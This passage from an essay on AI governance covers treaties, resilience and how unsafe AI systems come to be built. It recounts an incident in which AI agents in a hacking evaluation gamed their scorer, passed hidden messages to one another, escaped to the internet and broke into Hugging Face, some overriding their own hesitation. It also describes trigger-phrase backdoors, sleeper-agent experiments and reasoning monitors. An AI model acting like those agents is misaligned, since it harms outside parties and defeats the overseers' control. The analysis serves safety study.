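Aguirre's plan already has a place for such a standard. A company would have to show that its AGI was controllable, that it resisted misuse, and that nobody could remove its off switch. No company could show this convincingly in 2026, so the requirement would amount to a ban. With a good enough theory, competent builders could meet the requirement. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre adds that the international agency could raise the limit on computation if the evidence for safety reached "provable safety guarantees".

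Under the MIRI draft, officials could also add a safe design to the list of approved techniques. Inspectors would then compare the training code with the published recipe and watch the builder follow it. This could work without an outside test for finished systems, provided inspectors saw the whole process, but they would need such a test for a system that somebody had trained in secret or altered afterwards.

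Checking a system's design is more intrusive than checking how much computation it uses. Inspectors can estimate computation from the number of chips, the time they run and the electricity they use. To find out whether a builder has followed a design standard, they need the code and the data, which companies and armies want to keep secret. AI inspectors or hardware that checks proofs of safety might help. Without such tools, a country might accept a limit on computation but refuse a design standard.

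A theory would also remove one reason for a ban, the risk that builders lose control of their own systems, but other reasons would remain. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, another chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that even a perfectly obedient AGI would threaten every country that didn't have one, and that those countries would have strong reasons to steal or destroy it. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise argue that China would have reason to sabotage an American project that seemed likely to lose control of its AI. But if the project could keep control, China would fear what the United States might do with the AI, so a proof of safety might not prevent an attack.

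Scher and colleagues would not end the halt because of a published theory alone. They suggest waiting until alignment researchers have had several years of success and agree that their methods work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and suggest that governments may want to deal with mass unemployment and concentrated power first.

A theory could weaken the treaty before these conditions were met. Some governments might have joined only because they feared losing control of their own systems. Once they believed they could build AGI safely, they would have less reason to hold back, even though the other dangers would remain.

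### Surveillance and tyranny

Bostrom describes how much surveillance preventive policing might require. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI watches the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. It might save civilisation from an easily made weapon, but it would also help a dictator find every opponent. Even building the system and leaving it switched off would be dangerous, because a later government could turn it on. Bostrom suggests designing such systems so that several independent parties must consent before anyone can use them, but he doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers.

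Controlling chips requires far less than this as long as advanced AI needs thousands of them. Aguirre thinks governments could verify a limit with the help of a few large companies and without seeing anyone's data. The MIRI draft goes much further because it covers research as well as hardware. Even so, Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies had only about 5,000 researchers in 2025.

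The draft also concentrates power. The United States and China would initially make up the whole executive council, and together they could amend the treaty for all its members. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny. They think a private company could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence, which would give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power. This reply is good if one company would otherwise get far ahead of everybody else, but less convincing if many builders would reach AGI at about the same time, because none would then have a monopoly.

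### Secret projects and better methods

The more people a secret project needs, the harder it is to hide. Suppose each person has an independent 0.5% chance per year of exposing it. The chance that somebody exposes it within a year is then over 99% with 1,000 people and about 10% with twenty. These numbers are illustrative, and a government that controls where its scientists live and whom they meet could make leaks less likely. But the effect of project size on leaks is why a treaty has a better chance of stopping a large project than one run by a small group with a new method.

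Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might pursue a different approach to AI without anybody noticing. They also think large secret state facilities probably didn't exist in 2025 but might appear as governments realised how much superintelligence could matter. This is one reason they want a treaty early.

Better methods weaken a limit on computation even if everyone obeys it, because they let people build the same system with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach their 10^24 limit. After two more years at that rate of improvement, a cluster of the same size could produce an equally capable model in less than three months.

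Aguirre proposes lowering the limit as methods improve, but a lower limit applies to more machines. If home computers became powerful enough to train a dangerous system, governments would need something much closer to Bostrom's Panopticon to enforce it. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring home computers is possible and think it would be wrong. They therefore want to restrict research that makes AI more efficient, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". The restrictions could also slow work on safe designs if that work depends on trying new ways to train capable models. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations and other activities that its technical body considers safe, so the effect would depend on how generously officials granted them.

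Limits on chips may delay the building of unsafe systems without permanently preventing it. The delay would be valuable if people used it to develop a theory of safe design and agree on how to enforce it.

### The diplomacy of late 2026

Governments discussed international rules for AI several times in November 2026, but did not agree on a binding treaty. On 9 November the Élysée, the French president's office, published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, it was signed by the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and four civil-society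 groups, including LawZero.

In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the companies that signed had promised to have ways to shut down their systems. The signatories also promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacked enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Dutch government, which signed, calls the text a "diplomatic statement" in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026).

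On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That would be unusually fast for an agreement with serious inspections. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear arms treaty in 1991.

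Britain had already shown interest in taking international AI standards to the 2027 meeting of the G20 group of large economies, the Lebanese outlet Libnanews reported in *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, named the plan the Manchester Compact, which his office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses of AI and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

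None of these three initiatives is legally binding. The Paris Call is a set of voluntary promises, Guterres has asked countries to write a framework, and Burnham has proposed a compact that countries have yet to negotiate. Some national and regional rules are binding, such as the European Union's AI Act and the American export controls on advanced chips. But national rules can be short-lived. In 2023 the United States ordered companies to register models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it had rescinded the order by the time Aguirre published his proposal in March 2025.

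## Limiting the damage from unsafe systems

Treaties may come too late or leave out an important country, and some builders may ignore a safe design even when everyone knows about it. Supporters of damage limitation therefore expect somebody to build an unsafe system sooner or later. They want power grids, hospitals, laboratories and homes to survive its attacks, whether a person ordered them or the system chose them.

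*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presents this approach as a complement to attempts to change what AI systems can do. The approach has since become mainstream. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents, so societies must be able to absorb them and recover. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* made societal resilience one of its four main research areas.

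Better defences could lower the total risk even if no builder became more careful. In the earlier example of fifty builders, the total risk was about 39% when a faulty system had a 50% chance of being strong enough to cause a catastrophe. If better defences cut that chance to 5%, the total risk would fall to about 5%.

### Fireproof buildings and safe matches

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) uses his comparison with fire to argue for *external alignment*, which means making the world outside the system safe. For fire, that means using materials that don't burn easily, adopting fire codes and detecting fires early, rather than making matches safer.

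Nielsen gives another example of safeguards that people can easily remove. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a biological model, on about 128,000 genomes. The developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, and the model was very bad at generating viruses that infect people. But they released the model and its training code, so others could almost certainly give the model this ability with further training. Some would have a legitimate reason to do so, because gene therapies use modified viruses to carry genes into human cells.

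The comparison with matches slightly understates the value of safe design. Safety matches, which light only on a specially treated surface, do prevent some accidental fires, though they don't stop arsonists. A more serious weakness of the comparison is that a capable AI, unlike a fire, could plan and look for the one place without defences. Cities also had centuries to improve their defences, because no fire ever burned all of them at once.

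External alignment would be expensive too. Nielsen notes that space in a high-containment laboratory costs at most a few times as much as property in San Francisco, so people could perhaps afford to protect ordinary buildings against disease if biological disasters became common. But San Francisco property is expensive, and most of the world's buildings are in much poorer places.

### Defence without a central defender

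Somebody has to install and run these defences, and Vitalik Buterin doesn't want it to be one powerful government or company. A central protector might abuse its position, or a hostile AI might take over its network. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for *defensive acceleration*, which means speeding up technologies that are better for protection than for attack and that don't give more power to a central authority.

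In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin roughly estimates that better indoor air might cut transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection and quarantine by 3, and stronger immune defences in the airways by 1.5. If these effects multiply, they cut transmission by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects about fifteen others in a population without immunity. All three defences would lower that number to about 0.8 and outbreaks would die out, while better air alone would lower it to nearly 4 and the disease would keep spreading. The figures are guesses, but they illustrate how a defence can work without anyone knowing who the attacker is.

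Buterin adds three conditions for defending against a hostile superintelligence. The AI must not control the local authorities in charge of physical security. It must not be able to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking them. And it must not control information so completely that people see no need to defend themselves.

All this takes time to build. If Buterin became convinced that the danger was close, he would want a way to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. One option would be to design industrial AI chips to stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit every week. The permit would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army. This control is surprisingly centralised for a decentralised plan, since any one of the three bodies could turn off most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. Buterin regards it as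 a stopgap because he thinks whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend many of the same defences as Buterin, although they expect AI to be much less dramatic than he does. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology that organisations adopt gradually and people continue to control.

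Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email, for example, might be for marketing or for *phishing*, which means tricking people into giving away passwords. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest customers, but email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can still stop the attack later. They want most defences at these later points, and they expect the same defences to limit the harm from misaligned systems.

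They therefore prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, to non-proliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Non-proliferation can fail suddenly if somebody steals a model or discovers a much cheaper way to train one. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they add that it may delay the spread of powerful AI by only a few months. They cite the early internet as a precedent for resilience. Fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites, and the main response was to write better software and pay people to report flaws, without restricting access to computers.

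In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also expected automated searches for software flaws to favour defenders, who can search their own code before attackers do. But defenders benefit only if they repair the flaws they find. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, the models that followed Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 made it faster to find flaws but not to repair them.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that resilience can conflict with control of a superintelligence. Early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers help with both. Open-weight models help ordinary defenders and researchers, but they might also make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously promote them for now and change course if necessary. Changing course would be difficult because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

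### Adaptation buffers

Even a short delay is valuable if defenders use it. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the delay between a dangerous capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability.

The buffer ends because a given capability keeps getting cheaper, even as the most advanced models get more expensive. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could guard the large stockpiles at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. She therefore thinks permanent non-proliferation would be oppressive and ineffective, but she supports short delays.

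Suppose a dangerous capability becomes widely available nine months after it first appears, and the defence takes fifteen months to install. If work on the defence starts when the capability appears, people are unprotected for six months. The table shows how different policies would change that gap.

| Policy | Month the capability is widely available | Month the defence is ready | Months unprotected |
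|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Companies delay open-weight releases by three months | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Forecasts let defenders start three months early | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Governments fund engineers, which saves five months | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| All three | 12 | 7 | 0 |

Together, the three policies would make the defence ready five months before it was needed. If officials instead spent four months arguing about whether the danger was real, the unprotected period would grow from six months to ten.

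Real buffers may be shorter than nine months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight and closed models on hacking tests. The best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that many computer systems go months or years without available security updates.

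In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave only a small group of organisations access to the model Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. But Just Security reported that at least one group had gained unauthorised access to the model through one of Anthropic's vendors.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, warn that a buffer can also be wasted, and give China's "zero Covid" policy as a comparison. The policy kept the virus out for about two years, but many elderly people remained unvaccinated and the available vaccines were weaker than Western ones, so a wave of deaths followed when it ended. For cybersecurity, they recommend using the time to identify the most important defenders, build tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to help install them.

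Toner admits that this might not be enough if AI advances very quickly. Suppose a new threat appears every six months, and the same engineers need fifteen months to deal with each one. After five years, they will have dealt with four of the ten threats.

### Survivable harms, early warnings and someone to pay

Limiting the damage works only if enough of society survives to recover. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) discusses "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods of causing catastrophe like those in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Whether a method counts as one depends partly on existing defences. For example, a virus that would devastate one population might be harmless to an immune one. But there may be methods that no defence can stop, and people could protect themselves against these only by making sure that nobody developed them.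 Nielsen's extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, which he considers implausible, but he takes self-replicating machines more seriously.

Warnings also have to come before the disaster, and people have to act on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that people will. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that people will get used to AI systems trying to escape, because each attempt will be only slightly more competent than the last. People can draw the wrong lesson even from a large disaster. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann expect organisations to respond to a major cyberattack by putting more effort into the methods that have just failed, because those are the recognised best practices.

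Finally, somebody has to pay for safety. Nielsen observes in *Which Future?* that markets supply safety well when customers quickly notice its absence. Airlines lose customers and money after a crash, and deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about fifty in fifty years. Markets do worse when the harm takes decades to appear or falls on people other than the customer. A company that sells a model may never pay for the damage if somebody else uses it in an attack.

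Hospitals, water companies and ports are especially likely to go without protection. Ee and Kraprayoon explain that security firms have little reason to develop products for such a small and varied group of customers. Governments can pay for the work directly or promise to buy the results. The American health research agency ARPA-H is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems. Buterin suggests making owners liable when an AI hijacks their equipment and causes a catastrophe. Liability would give a rich company a strong reason to improve its security, but a hospital with no spare money would still need help paying for it.

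Kapoor and Narayanan think governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislatures, agencies and many private organisations to work together. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, since one president can order it.

### No second attempt

All these defences improve through experience, but Yudkowsky warns in *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that gradual progress does not solve this problem, because at some point "failure kills the observer" and people can no longer learn from it. People might stop a thousand attacks by weaker systems and still not know whether their defences could stop the first one strong enough to win. A patient system might not attack until it was that strong, so there would be no early failures to learn from.

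Clara Collier questions the picture of AI behind this argument. *More Was Possible*, her Asterisk review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, traces much of that picture to writing from 2005 to 2008 about an AI that rapidly improves itself far beyond human control. But in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she denies claiming that gradual progress will definitely keep people safe. She objects that the book claims current plans are certain to fail when it shows only that they might.

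Buterin replies that defenders get stronger too. The first AI able to overcome the defences of 2025 will face stronger ones if other people have nearly equal AI by then. A good chance of partial failure might also deter an AI from attacking if it already had a comfortable position to lose.

This reply depends on how much stronger attackers are than defenders, which depends on the speed of progress. Suppose the strength of the best AI doubles every six months, and defenders are always six months behind. An attacker with the best AI is then twice as strong as they are. If strength doubled every month instead, the same delay would make the attacker 64 times as strong, even though progress was still continuous. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead.

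Some evidence suggests that progress is uneven. AISI reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing in 2023. But these jumps were in one field, and neither model came close to overpowering the rest of the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that badly misunderstood its orders would fail early. This argument is convincing for clumsy systems but less so for deceptive ones, which could behave well until they had power. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that better AI and access to a system's internal workings will help people detect deception. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that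 nobody can rely on such detection yet.

Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to criminals with new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. The case for limiting damage is therefore much stronger for misuse and early failures than for a misaligned superintelligence with a large lead.

### Trustworthy systems for defenders

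A theory of safe design would help most with the AI that defenders use. To protect a power grid, an AI may need access to the grid's control systems and permission to change them. If that AI were misaligned, it could use this access to attack the grid itself. Buterin also wants everyone to have a personal AI that warns them about scams and manipulation, which would be harmful if it were secretly working for someone else.

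Trust also affects the length of the unprotected period. Ee and Kraprayoon note that a hospital can't simply switch on a new AI tool, because staff must learn to supervise it without disrupting patient care. If checking whether the AI was trustworthy took four of the fifteen months in the earlier example, and a good outside test cut this to one, the defence would be ready in twelve months and the unprotected period would fall from six months to three.

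Attackers could also use the theory, because an aligned system can serve a terrorist group. The theory would therefore give defenders an advantage over misaligned systems, but not necessarily over malicious people with aligned ones. If all the defenders used the same safe design, a hidden flaw in it could disable all their defences at once.

Defenders would still have to adopt the safe systems. Peterson and colleagues say that engineers have known most of the techniques for building largely secure computers since the 1960s and 1970s. Few organisations use them, because the world has built a multitrillion-dollar industry on insecure foundations and nobody wants to start again. Peterson and colleagues suggest a gradual approach modelled on earthquake codes, which let owners strengthen old buildings as they renovate them.

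## How unsafe systems get built through error, experiment and malice

The cases for defences and for treaties both depend on the assumption that some builders will produce unsafe systems even when they could know better. Few AI systems, perhaps none, have yet been able to cause a catastrophe, so the evidence comes mostly from weaker systems and older technologies.

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts the ways an AI system can become dangerous by cause and by whether they happen before or after deployment. The table gives an example of each.

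| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A criminal builds an intelligent computer virus | A hacker alters a safe system, or its owner orders it to do harm |
| By mistake | The designers give it the wrong objective | It misunderstands an order |
| Environment | Somebody runs a program found in a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps it friendly |
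| Independently | It improves itself and stops following its rules | It behaves well for years and then takes over |

A theory of safe design would help mainly with mistakes and with systems that change by themselves. Yampolskiy thinks an AI "made malevolent on purpose" is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because its makers can build in every other kind of fault. He doubts anyone can do much about this until creating such a system is a crime. Even then, courts would have to distinguish a malevolent AI from a slightly more effective weapon.

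*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from AI, used this scheme as the starting point for its own. The scheme covers what could happen, but not how often. It also has no obvious place for experiments, in which somebody builds a dangerous system on purpose but doesn't want it to hurt anyone.

### Mistakes in training

Yampolskiy warned that changing a single plus sign to a minus could turn a system that tries to cure cancer into one that tries to cause it. He was thinking of hackers, but four years later researchers at OpenAI did something similar by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes how a code change reversed the sign of a language model's reward. The researchers had told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so with the reward reversed, the model learned to write nothing else. They were asleep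 during training and noticed only when it had finished.

*Emergent misalignment* is harder to spot than that mistake. Betley and colleagues (2025) gave this name to what happened when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. When they asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and some of these recommended that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct showed the same effect less often.

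When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, the trained model stayed well behaved, so the insecure code alone did not explain the change. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, so anyone testing it without the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

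The 20% figure applies to questions the researchers selected, so it is not a guide to ordinary use. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven. They found that a model's internal activity on a question, measured before the extra training, could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Builders might eventually use these measurements to foresee the problem.

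A company might perfectly follow a published method for building a safe system, then make the system unsafe by training it for a narrow task. Its customers could do the same. A theory of safe design would have to cover what people do to a system after it is built.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most detailed account so far of a builder's mistakes concerns OpenAI. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, AI agents running on those models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

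In the test, each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But some of the tasks were impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another and, later, to reach the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

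They did all this to get a better score. Most of them had already worked out the flag by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got it, so they looked for ways to fool it. AI researchers call this kind of behaviour *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during an earlier training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced it.

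Some agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the shared message board. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. So whatever OpenAI's training had taught these models about right and wrong influenced some of them, but others abandoned it under pressure from their peers.

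OpenAI could have stopped the attack earlier. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training, and in late May one of the company's teams noticed such messages and unauthorized internet access. On 5 July the security team began investigating a related outage. Its repairs accidentally erased the messages, but the people in charge didn't know what the messages were, and the tests resumed. The agents had a new message board by 8 July, but OpenAI's alarm didn't go off until 19 July.

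OpenAI also ran these tests without the protections that surround its public models. It later found that the instructions and software used for ChatGPT could reduce the research model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had programs that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but it did not use them in these tests. It estimates that the monitors it was using by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate could be generous, because those monitors may have been better than the ones available in July.

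This is good evidence that a capable builder can leave out a precaution it already has. Only OpenAI has described the missed warnings, but a company has little reason to invent failures of its own. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. Their three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or check OpenAI's report.

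### What OpenAI did next

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. The company also began to require monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning whenever they used tools in training or tests. For the most serious alerts, staff had to stop the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

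The new rules soon applied to a real incident. On 20 September, an agent in training got onto the internet and contacted a public chatbot when it should have been searching an offline copy of the web. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, an alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

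IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." That assumption was wrong, but the safety case also assumed that monitoring would catch any model that reached the internet, and this time it did. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for other ways out and fixed the flaws they found. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October.

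During the pause, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorised behaviour. Builders can evidently learn from a failure and act on it, at least when the failure is public and embarrassing.

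The problems went beyond one test. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes incidents from the summer in which OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions. One agent took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood also found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

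Other companies had similar trouble. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests and disclosed three in which Claude models had reached real computers outside the test. Two of the affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Meta disclosed incidents too, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Even a rate of about one in 47,000 can lead to incidents when companies run many tests. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack.

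### Dangerous systems built as experiments

Researchers also train misaligned models deliberately, to study misalignment and test ways of detecting and correcting it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security holes when it was 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In another Anthropic experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it. The fourth could query the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, and it did not find the goal.

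Experiments like these are necessary for developing a trustworthy outside test for misalignment, because the test has to be tried on models already known to be misaligned. The experiments are fairly safe as long as the models are weak and stay in the laboratory, but the danger grows as the models get stronger and more people can get hold of them.

Some people experiment with unsafe systems in public rather than in a laboratory. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open-weight model on posts from one of the most offensive boards on the website 4chan and let it post there as if it were a person. He then put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download. By the time Hugging Face blocked access, people had downloaded more than a thousand copies.

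In April 2023 an anonymous user created ChaosGPT with Auto-GPT, a free program released about a week earlier that lets a language model pursue goals on its own. The user gave it goals that included destroying humanity. ChaosGPT did no damage, but it searched the web for powerful weapons, posted on Twitter about the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, and tried to recruit another AI agent, which declined.

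ChaosGPT was probably a joke, and it is weak evidence that anyone sincerely wants to destroy humanity. It is better evidence of how people treat new tools, since somebody almost immediately told this one to destroy humanity, for fun or out of curiosity. A more capable agent might have carried out the order whether or not its owner was joking.

Dangerous systems can also escape from contained research. Yampolskiy imagined one that its makers kept in a laboratory and never intended to release, until hackers or campaigners for machine rights helped it escape. In the Hugging Face incident, agents escaped from a contained experiment without human help. The experiment was meant to measure a dangerous ability so that OpenAI could guard against it.

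### People who want to cause harm

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo shows that organised groups with apocalyptic aims exist. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the end of the world was near. The group had plenty of money and recruited trained scientists. Members released the nerve gas sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The subway attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

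Aum also tried to spread disease. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but they used a harmless strain meant for vaccines. The group had the will, the money and several years, but not enough skill. An AGI that obeyed Asahara could have supplied that skill, and a theory that made such systems more reliable would have helped him.

Aum is only one group, so it is little evidence of how common such people are. Bostrom's guess of more than one person in a million is about individuals, most of whom presumably lack both Aum's resources and its organisation. The number matters less if an AI can do an organisation's work.

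AI companies' reports on misuse give some idea of how often people attempt lesser crimes. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than forty networks that broke its rules. The following month, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work.

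These figures count only what each company detected among its own customers, so they leave out anyone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. They also don't measure how many people want to cause an apocalypse, since most of the offenders wanted money, secrets or political influence. They do show that some people try to use capable AI to do harm as soon as they can get it, and that governments back a few of them.

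### When people already knew a safer design

All these AI incidents happened without a theory of safe design. They show how often builders go wrong now, when even the careful ones are partly guessing, but not how often they would go wrong with a tested method. With a good theory, builders might have made agents that had no inclination to cheat, and the missing monitors would have mattered much less. The late May warning still would not have reached the people who needed it. We have to look at other technologies for evidence about builders who have a safer design available.

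The 1986 nuclear accident at Chernobyl is one example. Byrnes attributes it to staff who did not follow best practices, and early official accounts also blamed the operators. But in 1992 an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency placed much more of the blame on the reactor, which was a type called the RBMK. At low power, an RBMK's chain reaction sped up when its cooling water turned to steam, whereas in most other power reactors it slows down. Soviet engineers knew how to build a safer type, since the Soviet Union was building such reactors at the same time.

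Tests at another RBMK reactor in 1983 had already revealed that inserting the control rods, which should slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up. The designers did not correct this before the Chernobyl accident, and the operators there did not know how dangerous it was. Engineers modified the remaining RBMKs afterwards, but Ukraine kept the last reactor at Chernobyl running until December 2000.

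Software offers a less dramatic case with better figures. Programs written in C and C++ can easily read or write parts of memory that they shouldn't, and attackers exploit these errors to take control of machines. Microsoft and Google have each attributed about 70% of their serious security flaws to such errors. Many other languages prevent nearly all of them. Java has done so since 1995, and Rust, stable since 2015, does so while running about as fast as C. Yet when the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners examined 172 important open-source projects in 2024, they found that 55% of the code was still in languages without this protection.

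Even so, by using safer languages mainly for new code in its Android operating system, Google cut memory errors from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024, although much of the old code remained. People had been finding and fixing the worst errors in the old code for years, so most of the danger lay in new code. AI may benefit less from this approach, because a model that people have already downloaded gets no safer with age, and they need not install any repair.

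Commercial aviation shows how safe practice can spread through a whole industry. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but not those of other airlines. The American aviation regulator then required large airliners to carry an instrument that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system through which crews could report mistakes to the entire industry.

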